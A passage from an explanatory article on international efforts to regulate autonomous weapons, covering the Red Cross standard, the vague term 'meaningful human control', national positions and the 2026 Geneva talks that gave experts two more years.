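| India | Existing law, with no new binding treaty for now | No |

The Red Cross standard, the most detailed, would ban weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict, and would restrict others by type of target, area, duration and number of attacks. People can predict what software using the sample rule will do with a given set of readings, but not whom it will shoot at if an enemy controls which replies get through. A weapon with this rule might meet the standard on a ship alone in mid-ocean but not beside a busy airport. The standard's ban on targeting people would probably not apply, because the weapon attacks aircraft and missiles, even though some of the aircraft carry people.

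The phrase "meaningful human control" has helped campaigners unite many governments, but it has no agreed meaning, as Cummings complained. If it means that a person must judge each target, it forbids the sample rule unless someone approves every shot, and it would also rule out the automatic modes of Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx. If it means that a person must understand the weapon and limit where and when it operates, which is close to what the Red Cross wants, a well-informed captain could meet it by switching the weapon on.

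China's position is less strict than it sounds. In 2018 its diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but a 2022 working paper described unacceptable weapons as those that combine five features: they are lethal, run without any human control from start to finish, cannot be stopped, strike indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon with an off switch would seem to fall outside that description, as would the sample rule, which does not learn.

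Britain said in 2022 that weapons that choose and attack targets without appropriate human involvement would be unacceptable, but it did not insist on this involvement at the moment of firing. Its position is similar to the American one. India voted against a 2023 General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, arguing that the subject belonged in the existing Geneva talks. Russia also voted against it and has been the most persistent opponent of new rules.

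### Two more years in Geneva

Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and makes decisions by consensus. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had called for a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that in October, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Committee resolutions go to the full Assembly for a final vote, usually in December, and aren't binding even if adopted.

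The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva the following month. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it open negotiations on binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), and Russia's procedural objections forced several meetings to be cancelled. Delegates finally agreed after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

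Nations at UN talks gave a group of government experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal status. A binding protocol is possible, but nobody has promised one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could see the glass as half empty. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports.

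The experts are unlikely to propose that a person approve every shot. Such a rule would outlaw automatic defences, such as the Phalanx naval gun, that several members have used for decades, and any one of those members could block it. Limits on targets, area and duration are more likely to be agreed, because navies could accept them without giving up these defences.

States that want stricter rules could negotiate them outside the CCW, as they did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. A majority could then agree without Russian or American consent. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither the mine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty.
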